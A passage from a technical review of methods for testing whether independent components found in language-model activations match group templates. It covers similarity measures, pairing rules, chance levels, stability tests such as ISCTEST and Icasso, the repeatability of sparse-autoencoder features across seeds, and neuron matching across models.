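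If the analyst already knows the subgroups, the labels can guide the analysis. In *Independent Filter Analysis for Group Discrimination in fMRI*, Souweidane, Llera and colleagues point out that the usual reduction step may discard the differences between groups of participants. Their method keeps both the directions that distinguish the groups and those they share, then separates the components. With the labels "code" and "news", a pattern specific to code could be one of the ten directions kept even if it explained little of the pooled variance. Because the labels help select the components, an analyst would need new texts to test whether the components distinguish code from news.

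### Fitting the template and its versions together

Dual regression treats the template as fixed, so any error in it carries over to every individual version. Zheng, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *PathFinder*, estimate the template and the individual versions together. They arrange data matrices in a grid and approximate the matrix in row d and column m as

X_dm ≈ A_d S_mᵀ.

Matrices in the same row share A_d, and matrices in the same column share S_m. The algorithm alternates between improving all the A_d and improving all the S_m. Many rotations of the result fit equally well, so the researchers can run ICA afterwards to choose one.

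When the individuals are texts, a grid that imitates dual regression has one row per text. Its first column contains the activations of every text, and the table they share, S₀, holds the templates. Each text also has its own column, which is filled only in that text's row and gives its individual maps. The two entries in a text's row share token courses, so the templates and the individual maps influence each other. On resting brain scans, Zheng and colleagues found that the group and individual maps closely resembled those from dual regression.

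PathFinder can also predict a missing matrix if the others in its row and column are available. The researchers tested this with six runs of an experiment in which people watched moving shapes. The grid had one row for activity in the visual cortex and another for the images on the screen. They removed the images of a rotating wedge from one run and recovered them from the other 11 matrices. When they left out one hemisphere of the brain, they could recover only one side of the picture.

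A prediction of this kind can fail, so its success is better evidence than a fitted map alone. An analyst could use the same design for a group of models by putting the models in the rows and the texts in the columns, hiding one model's activations for one text, and testing whether the shared components predict them.

The studies of fitting methods described here used brain scans or simulated data, not artificial neural networks.

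## Deciding whether an individual component matches a template

Running ICA on a new text returns components in arbitrary order, and some may not correspond to any template. To decide which components match, the analyst needs a measure of similarity, a rule for pairing components with templates, and a chance level, which is the similarity expected when there is no real correspondence. In the main study, the templates come from a group of texts, and the individuals are additional texts run through the same model. In the brain studies below, the individuals are people.

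### Measures of similarity

Liu and colleagues compare modules by their IoU. For modules A and B,

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where the bars stand for the number of neurons in a set. The IoU is 0 when the modules share no neurons and 1 when they are identical. Brain researchers often use the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which ranks pairs in the same order but gives higher values. An IoU of 0.2 equals a Dice coefficient of 0.33.

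A difference in size between a module and a template limits their IoU. A module of 10 neurons that lies entirely inside a template of 100 scores only 0.1. *A Cortical Folding Pattern-Guided Model of Intrinsic Functional Brain Networks*, a brain-imaging paper from 2018, divides the overlap by the size of the template alone. That measure doesn't penalize a module for being too large, so a module containing every neuron in the model would score 1 against every template.

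Both measures depend on the cut-off used to turn weights into sets. In the six-neuron example from the beginning, the template had weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on neurons A, B and C, and the component from the restaurant receipt had 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Their IoU is 2/3 with a cut-off of 0.4, 1 with a cut-off of 0.55, and 1/2 with a cut-off of 0.7.

The correlation between the two neuron maps is 0.86 at any cut-off, because it uses all the weights. Pendse and colleagues take its absolute value because the sign of a component is arbitrary. But a few very large weights can dominate a correlation. For example, if one of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons has a weight of 100 in both maps, and all the other weights are unrelated noise with a variance of 1, the correlation is about 0.52.

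Analysts can also compare components by when they are active. This requires token courses for the same text, but the neurons need not correspond, so the method also works between models. In *FNF*, Liu and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, to test whether the activity of two modules rises and falls together. They average the correlation over the texts for every pair of modules and take the largest average as the score for two models. With 64 modules per model, this score is the largest of 4,096 averages, so the chance level must also be calculated as a maximum over that many pairs. They describe the correlation as an indicator, not a yes-or-no criterion. Two modules in the same model can have identical token courses even if they share no neurons.

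### Rules for pairing

Suppose an analyst has three templates and three components from a new text, with these IoU values:

| | Component a | Component b | Component c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Template 2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Template 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The number of matches above 0.2 depends on the rule:

- **Any pair above the threshold.** There are four matches. Template 1 matches two components, and component a matches all three templates.
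- **Best match for each template.** There are three matches, all with component a.
- **One-to-one, taking the best remaining pair each time.** Template 1 takes component a. The other templates are left with values of 0.15 or less, so there is one match.
- **One-to-one, with the highest total.** Template 1 takes b, template 2 takes a, and template 3 takes c, for a total of 1.15. Two of these pairs are above 0.2.

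The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity without trying all the possibilities, of which there are 3.6 million for ten templates and ten components. It does not pair template 1 with component a, the most similar pair in the table, because template 2 would then lack a good match. It also pairs template 3 with component c, at a similarity of 0.10, because nothing else is left, so an analyst still needs a threshold to reject weak matches.

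The appropriate rule depends on the question. To count the texts that contain a version of a template, the analyst can take the best match in each text and check whether it passes a threshold. A one-to-one rule suits a comparison of whole sets of components. Counting every pair above the threshold answers neither question directly, because one text can add several matches to the total.

### The match counts of the main study

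Liu and colleagues counted every pair above a threshold. They extracted ten components from each new text and, for each of the ten templates, counted the components with an IoU above 0.2. Their totals by type of text are these:

| | News | Encyclopedia | Mathematics | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 | 2,716 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 | 648 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 19 |

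The paper's wording suggests that there were 100 new texts of each type, which would give each model 4,000 individual components and 40,000 pairs to check. The share of pairs that matched was 6.8% for GPT-2, 1.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.05% for ChatGLM3-6B.

These figures are hard to convert into numbers of texts. GPT-2's template 1 has 208 matches among encyclopedia articles, so some of the 100 articles must contain several. Since each article has only ten components, the matches could come from as few as 21 articles or from all 100. A component can also match more than one template, as some must have in GPT-2's code samples, where 1,000 components produced 1,021 matches.

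In the larger models, a few templates account for most of the matches. Templates 7 and 10 have 441 of Qwen2.5-3B's 648 matches, while template 4 has none. In ChatGLM3-6B, template 6 has 11 of the 19 matches, and five of the ten templates have none. Qwen's templates 7 and 10 have equal or nearly equal counts for three of the four text types: 64 each for news, 73 and 70 for encyclopedia articles, and 55 each for mathematics. Either the same components match both templates, or two patterns tend to occur in the same texts. The counts for code, 58 and 2, suggest that the two templates are not near-copies, provided that all four columns refer to the same set of templates.

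Liu and colleagues conclude from the GPT-2 and Qwen results that language models contain recurring functional patterns. Whether the results support this depends on how many matches would occur by chance, which they don't report.

### Splitting and merging

A text can supply several matches when ICA splits a template's module into parts. *Inferring task-related networks using independent component analysis in magnetoencephalography*, a 2012 brain study, warns that extracting too many components can divide a single functional process, while extracting too few can merge several networks.

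Pendse and colleagues explain how a split can fit the data. Suppose a component contributes a·s to the data, where s is its map and a its time course. ICA may be able to approximate it as

a·s ≈ a₁·s₁ + a₂·s₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are similar time courses and s₁ and s₂ are maps of different parts. If the two time courses are identical, the approximation becomes exact when s = s₁ + s₂. In a language model, one half of a module's neurons would go into one component and the other half into another, with similar token courses.

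Splitting has an odd effect on the number of matches. Take a template with 60 neurons that an individual analysis divides into equal parts, with no neurons left out or added:

| Parts | IoU of each part with the template | Matches above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0 |

The text contains the whole template in every row, but the number of matches rises to four and then drops to zero. Each matching module must contain more than a fifth of the template, so modules that share no neurons can produce at most four matches. If a text has five or more matches to one template, some of the matching modules must share neurons.

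Merging has the opposite effect. If one individual component combines two templates of 30 neurons each, with no neurons in common, its module has an IoU of 0.5 with both, so the component counts as two matches.

To detect a split or a merge, an analyst can report what percentage of the template lies in the individual module and what percentage of the individual module lies in the template. For each of the six parts above, these are 17% and 100%, which points to a split. A merged component shows the reverse pattern.

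*Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) cites earlier work in which the default mode network appears as one component when researchers extract ten, and as up to four when they extract 50. *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks* (2013) found interpretable networks at every number of components tested and recommends analysing data at several. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a method other than ICA, similarly found that one large programming module in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct split into several specialised ones when the number of modules rose from 10 to 20.

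The main study extracted ten components from the pooled texts and ten from each individual text, but the two sets may differ in detail. The pooled components have to cover the wide range of content in 100 or more texts, while those from a single article can divide its patterns more finely, or several of them can capture patterns that hardly occur elsewhere.

### Why larger models have fewer matches

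Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions into finer components, so ten components from a short text cannot reach the templates' level of detail. They do not think that larger models have fewer stable modules, and they expect more matches with longer texts and more components.

Text length does not explain the pattern well on its own. If it did, news should have the fewest matches, because AG News items are short, usually a headline and a sentence or two. News does have the fewest in GPT-2, but in Qwen2.5-3B it has slightly more than encyclopedia articles, whose samples are typically hundreds of tokens long. ChatGLM3-6B has too few matches for a comparison.

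Alternatively, the templates may describe individual texts poorly in the larger models. Ten pooled components can capture only a small part of what 114,688 neurons do, and they may reflect a few unusual texts or differences between types of text. A single text could then contain stable modules that match none of the templates.

One could test these explanations by extracting 20 or 40 components from longer texts. If Liu and colleagues are right, the number of matches should rise, and several individual modules together should cover a template. If the templates are poor, extra components should make little difference. Varoquaux and colleagues' two stability scores would also help distinguish the explanations. Finer division can lower the score for individual maps while the subspace score stays high, whereas poor templates would lower both.

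Module size may also affect matching. In a later experiment in the main study, the smallest ChatGLM3-6B module had 761 neurons and the largest had 4,016. Even if the smallest lay wholly inside the largest, their IoU would be 0.19, just too low to count as a match. The templates and individual components may have differed less in size, but Liu and colleagues do not report those sizes.

### The threshold of 0.2

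Liu and colleagues chose 0.2 because, in their experience, networks above that value look "reasonably similar on subjective visual inspection". If two modules of equal size have an IoU of 0.2, each shares a third of its neurons with the other.

Such a low threshold makes it risky to treat all matches to one template as versions of the same thing. Suppose a template and two individual modules each have 30 neurons. One module shares 11 neurons with the template, and the other shares a different 11. Both have an IoU of 0.22 with the template and count as matches, but the two modules may have no neurons in common.

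Values near 0.2 are normal in some brain research. The 2023 paper *Multi-head attention-based masked sequence model for mapping functional brain networks*, which shares an author with the main study, uses the same formula to compare brain networks with templates for 24 task conditions. The average overlap was 0.202, 0.231 or 0.295, depending on the method, and the researchers judged that the best method identified the networks accurately.

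Such a low value is harder to justify in a language model. Imperfect alignment between people's brains can reduce the overlap between maps of the same network, but texts run through one model need no alignment, so any mismatch must come from the texts, from ICA or from the cut-off.

### What to expect by chance

GPT-2's ten modules in the later experiment had 37 neurons on average, so 30 is a realistic size for an example. If two modules are random draws of 30 neurons from all 9,216, they share on average

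30 × 30 / 9,216 ≈ 0.1 neurons.

An IoU above 0.2 requires 11 shared neurons, and the probability of that is less than one in 10²⁰. By this standard, even ChatGLM3-6B's 19 matches are far too many to be chance. (With modules of about 2,500 neurons, its average size, random overlap would give an IoU of only 0.01.)

But some neurons may be so active, whatever the text, that they enter many modules. Suppose both modules are random draws from 80 such neurons. They then share on average

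30 × 30 / 80 ≈ 11 neurons,

which gives an IoU of about 0.23, and 64% of random pairs pass the threshold. With a pool of about 120 neurons, roughly 7% of pairs pass, which is close to the rate that Liu and colleagues found in GPT-2. In this scenario a match shows only that both modules draw on the same active neurons. It is no evidence that particular neurons belong together.

Two papers give some reason to expect habitually active neurons. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that many language models have last-layer dimensions with extreme activations for most inputs, and traced them to a tendency to predict frequent words. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found extreme activations mainly in a small, fixed set of dimensions. Neither result concerns the MLP outputs that the main study recorded, and after centring, an activation that is always extreme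 affects ICA only if it also varies. But if individual neurons are not scaled, those that vary strongly pass the cut-off more easily.

GPT-2's counts do not fit the simplest version of this scenario. If all modules had 30 neurons and came from the same pool of 120, every template would have about 70 matches for each type of text, but the actual counts range from 0 to 208. Differences in module size could explain some of this range, but template 6 has 87 matches for news, 4 for encyclopedia articles, 6 for mathematics and 107 for code. If these figures refer to a single template, its size is constant, so the differences must come from the texts. Habitual activity could still explain many of the matches.

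Brain researchers face a comparable problem, because neighbouring parts of the brain tend to have similar values. According to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* (2025), this smoothness produces spurious similarity between unrelated maps, so the random maps used for comparison must be just as smooth. Kong, Spreng and colleagues (2025), in *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results*, provide software that compares a new map with published atlases. The software calculates the Dice coefficient, then recalculates it after each of 1,000 random rotations of a map over the brain's surface, which keep the map's shape but change its position.

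A component can significantly match more than one template in such a test. When Kong and colleagues compared two atlases, the default network in one overlapped significantly with two default networks in the other and with a network involved in control. They therefore advise looking at the size of the overlap as well as its significance. Matching networks by name is also unreliable, since the "salience" networks in four atlases covered largely different regions.

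Neurons in a language model aren't laid out on a surface, so a map of them can't be rotated. A suitable alternative is to shuffle the modules while preserving each module's size and the number of modules each neuron belongs to. For example, if neuron 5 is in module A but not B, and neuron 9 is in B but not A, the two can be swapped. After thousands of swaps, the neurons that are often active are still in many modules, but they no longer appear with particular other neurons more than chance would predict. Matches beyond those in the shuffled data would then be evidence of real groupings. Shuffling within each layer would also preserve the concentration of modules in the deeper layers.

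Pendse and colleagues extend RAICAR, a one-to-one matching method that ranks components by how similar they are across analyses. Users of the original method chose the cut-off "by eye" or set it arbitrarily. Pendse and colleagues instead pool the components from all the analyses, randomly redistribute them among the analyses, and repeat the matching. They then compare the similarity of each original set of matched components with the values from the shuffled sets. This method doesn't require random maps, and because the shuffled components are real, habitually active neurons would affect both sides of the comparison.

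This test is cautious when many components recur. If a component appears in every original analysis, about 63% of the shuffled ones still contain a copy of it, which raises the values attributed to chance. Pendse and colleagues found four standard brain networks significant at the 5% level in scans of 23 people, with 40 components per person. When they instead analyzed 50 random groups of five people, the number rose to eight. Pooling gives ICA more data, but any two groups also shared about one person on average, which may have contributed to the increase.

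### A test for components found in several datasets

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's method, ISCTEST, matches components across individuals without a template. It starts from a separate ICA for each individual and looks for components that are more similar across individuals than expected by chance. Each set of matching components then serves as one component of the whole group.

Under the null hypothesis, results are unrelated either because ICA failed and the estimated components are a random rotation of the true ones, or because the individuals have entirely different patterns. In both cases, the test requires an estimate of how similar two unrelated maps tend to be.

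Let γ be the correlation between a map from one individual and a map from another. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar assume that, under the null hypothesis, γ² follows the beta distribution

γ² ~ Beta(1/2, (ñ − 1)/2), with ñ = 1 / mean(γ²).

The mean is taken over all pairs of maps from different individuals. This is the distribution of the squared correlation between random directions in a space of ñ dimensions. The more similar the maps are in general, the smaller ñ is, and the higher a correlation must be to count as significant. No simulation is needed, because rotating an individual's components does not change the sum of the squared correlations.

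The test must also allow for the number of comparisons. For r individuals with n components each, it looks at the best match of each component and divides the error rate by n·r(r − 1)/2. With ten components from each of 100 texts, that is 49,500. For an overall error rate of 5%, the correlation that two maps need in order to start a group of matching components is as follows:

| Mean squared correlation | ñ | Correlation required |
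|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.84 |

A fixed threshold would treat all three cases alike. ISCTEST demands more when habitually active neurons make all the maps resemble one another.

However, real matches also raise the mean, and with few components the effect is large. If all ten components recur in every text with a correlation of 0.8, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0, real matches make up a tenth of all pairs and the mean squared correlation is 0.064. The required correlation then rises to about 0.93, so the test would miss every real match.

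Once two components have started a group, ISCTEST adds others one at a time, with at most one from each individual. Under single linkage, a new component needs a significant match with only one member, so the group can drift until its last member barely resembles its first. Complete linkage requires a significant match with every member, and median linkage with about half of them. The significance level for adding a component is less strict than the level for starting a group, because a false group is a more serious error than a false member.

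*ISCTEST*, Hyvärinen's web page for the software, gives [5, 3, 4, 0] as an example of the output for four individuals. This output means that component 5 of the first individual, component 3 of the second and component 4 of the third belong together, and that the fourth individual has no match.

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar tested the method on simulated brain maps for 12 people, half of whom shared 20 of their 40 components. They set the error rates for false groups and false members at 10% each. The chance of finding at least one false group was around 10% in most cases and reached 15% when the noise had heavy tails. The rate of false members stayed below 10%.

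They then analysed ten-minute resting scans of ten people:

| Components per person | Linkage | Groups found | Average members | Share of components in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Complete | 18 | 4.2 | 30% |
| 48 | Complete | 36 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 48 | Single | 25 | 6.9 | 36% |
| 75 | Complete | 93 | 3.9 | 49% |

With complete linkage, a typical group included only about four of the ten people. Real differences between people may be one reason. Another is that a network can be split across groups, as happened with parts of the default mode network. ICA may also select different components from a larger possible set each time it is run. The share of matched components was highest with 75 components per person, so extracting more components did not make them less consistent. Recurring artefacts could still pass the test.

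The appropriate version of ISCTEST for the main study's data would be an earlier one that Hyvärinen designed for temporal ICA, in which the neuron maps are columns of the mixing matrix. It weights the comparison by the covariance of the data, which it assumes is the same in every individual. This assumption is doubtful for texts as different as news and code. Under it, ñ equals the number of components, so with ten components from each of 100 texts, starting a group would require a weighted similarity of about 0.98. With 50 components per text, the threshold would be about 0.71, but many of the news items would be too short to yield that many.

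## Whether the same components return when the analysis is repeated

ICA always returns components, so an analyst needs a way to tell reliable ones from those that arise by chance. The 2009 paper *CanICA* notes that ICA does not rest on a testable hypothesis, which makes a decomposition hard to validate. One check is to repeat the analysis and see which components come back. Each run on data from the same model is then an individual, and the runs together form the group.

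### Random starts and samples of data

Algorithmic variation comes from the random starting point. In the earlier example, three sources lie 60 degrees apart in a plane, and the excess kurtosis is 3.5 at every angle. A search based on kurtosis therefore stops in whatever direction it starts, so two runs on identical data can return different components. Real activations are rarely so symmetrical, but there may still be several directions where the search can stop. Pendse and colleagues give other reasons why results vary, including the approximations that algorithms use for mutual information and data that do not fit the ICA model.

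Sampling variation in the data can prevent a component from returning even when the model responds in the same way. The component for "after" that Liu and Han found in GPT-2 Small behaves like a source active at about one token in 300. If tokens were independent draws, 37% of 300-token texts would contain no such token, and ICA could not find the component in those texts.

An individual component can therefore differ from its template for either reason, without any real difference between the individuals. Different comparisons help to separate the causes:

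| Comparison | What can make the components differ |
|---|---|
| Two runs on the same text | Random start |
| Two runs on resampled tokens from the same text | Random start, sample |
| One run on each of two texts | Random start, sample, real differences between the texts |

The usual way to resample is the bootstrap, which draws tokens at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original tokens and repeats some of the others.

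Repeating the analysis only from different random starts can make a fragile component look dependable. If a component exists only because of one extreme token, most starts may still lead to it, because the direction that isolates that token is far from Gaussian. But about 37% of bootstrap samples will leave out that token, and the component will be missing from them. Neighbouring tokens also depend on one another, so when the data include many texts, it is safer to resample whole texts than individual tokens.

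### Icasso

Johan Himberg and Aapo Hyvärinen developed Icasso in 2003 to measure how reliable ICA components are. The version below follows stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm*, part of the documentation for a Python library:

1. Choose the number of components, m, and run ICA R times from different random starts, with a new bootstrap sample each time if desired. This gives m × R components.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair, σ_ij, as the absolute value of their correlation. This ignores the arbitrary signs.
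3. Group the components by hierarchical clustering. Each component starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity until m clusters remain.
4. Represent each cluster by its centrotype, the member with the highest total similarity to the others.
5. Calculate a stability index for each cluster.

Twenty runs of 10 components each produce 200 components and 19,900 pairs. If the runs use different bootstrap samples, the analyst should compare neuron maps, because the token courses cover different tokens.

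The stability index of a cluster C is the mean similarity inside it minus the mean similarity between its members and all other components:

I(C) = (1/|C|²) Σ_{i,j in C} σ_ij − (1/(|C|·|C′|)) Σ_{i in C, j in C′} σ_ij,

where C′ contains the components outside the cluster. A value near 1 means that the cluster is tight and well separated.

Suppose four runs have each contributed one component to a cluster, with these similarities:

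| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Run 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Run 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Run 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The component from run 1 is the centrotype because its similarities to the others add up to 2.25, the highest total. The 16 cells add up to 11.2, so the mean similarity within the cluster is 0.70. If the mean similarity to components outside the cluster is 0.10, the index is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Without run 4, the mean within the cluster would be 0.93 and the index 0.83.

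The formula inflates the index of small clusters because it counts each component's similarity to itself, which is always 1. A component that appeared in only one run can form a cluster by itself. Its mean similarity inside the cluster is then 1, and if its mean similarity to components outside is 0.10, its index is 0.90, higher than that of the cluster in the table. The index is therefore informative only alongside the number of runs that contributed to the cluster.

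The fixed number of clusters also forces a stray component to join a cluster or take up one of its own. Icasso's plots of the components can make such cases visible. *Using Independent Component Analysis to detect exoplanet reflection spectrum from composite spectra* (2019), an astronomy paper, describes unreliable components as points outside any cluster. Pendse and colleagues criticise the choice of the number of clusters as subjective. Icasso also has no equivalent of their shuffling test for how much similarity to expect by chance.

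Stability can also help researchers choose the number of components. stabilized-ica describes a procedure that Kairov and co-workers developed for gene-expression data. They repeated the analysis with different numbers of components, ranked the components in each analysis by stability, and looked for the point where adding more produced many unstable ones. Such a point may not exist in other data.

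### Eight runs on sentence embeddings

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied a modified form of Icasso to embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They used English sentences paired with translations into ten languages, with up to 5,000 pairs per language. For each model and language, they ran FastICA with 32 components on the embeddings of the English sentences and their translations, so each row of the matrix was a sentence instead of a token.

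They focused mainly on the "peak" component, the one whose strength differs most, on average, between a sentence and its translation. They ran each analysis eight times on the same data, each from a different random start, and tested whether the peak components correlated strongly across runs.

| Embedding model | Languages with a stable peak component |
|---|---|
| LaBSE | 10 of 10 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 10 of 10 |
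| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 9 of 10 |
| bge-m3 | 7 of 10 |

Ukrainian in bge-m3 was one of the exceptions. Six of the eight runs agreed on the peak component, and the other two agreed only with each other, so 12 of the 28 possible pairs of runs disagreed. An analyst who took a template from one run and an individual component from another would have found a mismatch 43% of the time, even though the model and the sentences were identical.

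The disagreement may be less serious than it looks, because Myntti and colleagues selected the peak component separately in each run. All eight runs could contain the same two components and differ only in which one ranked first. Matching all 32 components across runs for this case would show whether the two differing runs also contain the component that ranked first in the majority.

They also measured how strongly the differences between sentences and their translations were concentrated in a few components. The standard deviation of this measure across runs was below 1% of its mean in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and language, including the Ukrainian case. A summary statistic can therefore be stable even when the component behind it differs between runs.

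These results come from favourable conditions, because Myntti and colleagues chose data and models with a clear peak. In preliminary tests, runs with more components showed no peak or failed to converge. The researchers also kept the sentences fixed, so they measured only the variation that comes from the algorithm. The counts by language do not cover the other 31 components.

### Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

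Researchers have studied repeatability more extensively in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small neural network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder gives each feature a direction in activation space, much like a neuron map. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed.

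Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and paired their features with the Hungarian algorithm. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%.

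Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a single SAE probably misses interpretable features that another seed would find. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

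Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reported a higher figure of about 0.80, also on Pythia-160M. They used SAEs with 16,384 features and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. This figure is the average cosine similarity of paired features, not the share of features that pass a threshold. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 1 and 40% had 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

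Song and colleagues found that rare features were much less consistent. Those active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. In their simulations, an SAE with more features than the data contained could recover the true features well and still vary between seeds, because several of its features matched the same true feature well.

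The studies disagree about whether TopK or standard SAEs are more consistent. TopK SAEs allow only a fixed number of features to be active at each token, whereas standard SAEs use a penalty to discourage activity. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent, and Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. The studies differed in dictionary size, training settings and measure of consistency, so architecture alone cannot explain the results.

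In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that fail to return. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. A feature counted as returning in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, features returned in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, returning in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%.

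The unstable features were active less often, and removing them damaged the reconstruction of the activations less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The share of unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable features did not return individually, but they occupied much the same subspace in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the unstable features from one seed described the unstable features from another seed almost as well as the other seed's own main directions did. This comparison between seeds is important because the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so it would capture about 60% of the squared length of a random vector by chance.

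A simulation showed how this could happen. Of 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80. Features in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. The earlier example of three sources in a plane is similar, since ICA can find the plane but not the sources. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

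They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically generated explanations could still score well. The same control would be useful for ICA, which also returns components from an untrained model.

### Why the SAE figures are not a benchmark for ICA

The ICA and SAE results are too different to show that ICA is more repeatable. ICA's peak component was stable in 36 of 40 cases, but this is one prominent component out of 32. The finding that only 30% of SAE features were shared covers a whole dictionary of 131,000 features, including very rare ones. The models and data also differed.

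The same similarity threshold can mean different things depending on which property of the components is compared. In the earlier example with two neurons, the sources were independent, but their neuron maps, (2, 1) and (1, 2), have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so a threshold of 0.7 would count them as the same component. Their token courses have a correlation of 0. Myntti and colleagues compared reading maps, the weights that measure a component's strength. In this example, the reading maps have a cosine similarity of −0.8, or 0.8 if the sign is ignored.

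Reproducible subspaces are also less informative for ICA when only the random start changes. PCA gives the same directions each time for the same data, and ICA then rotates them. Runs with the same number of components therefore span the same subspace, even if no individual component returns. Testing whether the subspace is reproducible requires different data, such as new texts or bootstrap samples.

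A fair comparison would require fitting ICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) several times to the same activations, comparing the same kind of vector, and reporting results separately for frequent and rare patterns. Song et al. and Paulo and Belrose varied only the random seed, so resampling the data would also be new for SAEs of the kind they studied.

### Repeated runs in the module studies

The studies that extract modules from language models provide little evidence on whether the same components return when the analysis is repeated. In the main study, where the group and the individuals are texts, Liu and colleagues describe no repeats from different random starts. The procedure described in *FNF* has no step for comparing repeated runs. In the pruning paper, Liu and colleagues merged the modules from many batches without measuring how well the modules agreed across batches.

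In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han label a component "stable" if it converged within a single fit, so a stable component could still be absent from the next run.

The lack of repeats does not undermine the matches in the main study, because differences between random starts are more likely to break a match than to create one, but it does make missing matches harder to interpret. For example, Template 4 in Qwen2.5-3B matched no component in any of the new texts. If it also failed to return in a repeat of the pooled analysis on the same data, the problem would probably lie in the template, and we could not learn anything about the new texts from its absence there.

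## Comparing components between different models

Components from different texts or repeated runs come from the same model, so an analyst can compare their neuron maps directly. Researchers can't do this with separately trained models, so they have to compare components by their activity on the same text.

### Why neuron numbers do not carry over

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that reordering the neurons within a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, does not change what the network computes. Because training starts from random weights, no function is tied to a particular position in the layer.

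In *FNF*, Liu and colleagues tested this on models with the same architecture as LLaMA2-7B-chat. For each of LLaMA2-7B-chat's 64 modules, they took the neurons with the same index numbers in another model and correlated the average activity of the two sets on the same texts. The mean correlation was 0.65 for CodeLlama-7B, which descends from the same base model. It was 0.005 for OpenLLaMA-7B and −0.001 for Amber, both trained from scratch on different data.

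Token courses avoid the problem because both models process the same text. If two courses match, the components respond similarly to that text, although they may affect the rest of each model differently.

### Matching single neurons

Early work compared single neurons in this way. Li and colleagues trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights and reached almost the same accuracy. They correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another across a large set of images. They then paired the neurons, either by matching each with its most correlated partner or by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

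Many neurons in the first layer had near-perfect counterparts, and only 17% had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

One-to-one pairing can fail even when two networks have learned the same thing. For example, if one network uses six neurons to represent faces and the other uses five, the sixth neuron is paired with one that is almost unrelated to it. Li and colleagues also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Good predictions took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

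They then clustered the neurons of both networks by these prediction weights and found many-to-many matches, such as four neurons in one network matching four in the other. They concluded that the networks shared small subspaces but not the individual directions within them. This is a reason to compare groups of neurons instead of single ones.

### How superposition hides similarity

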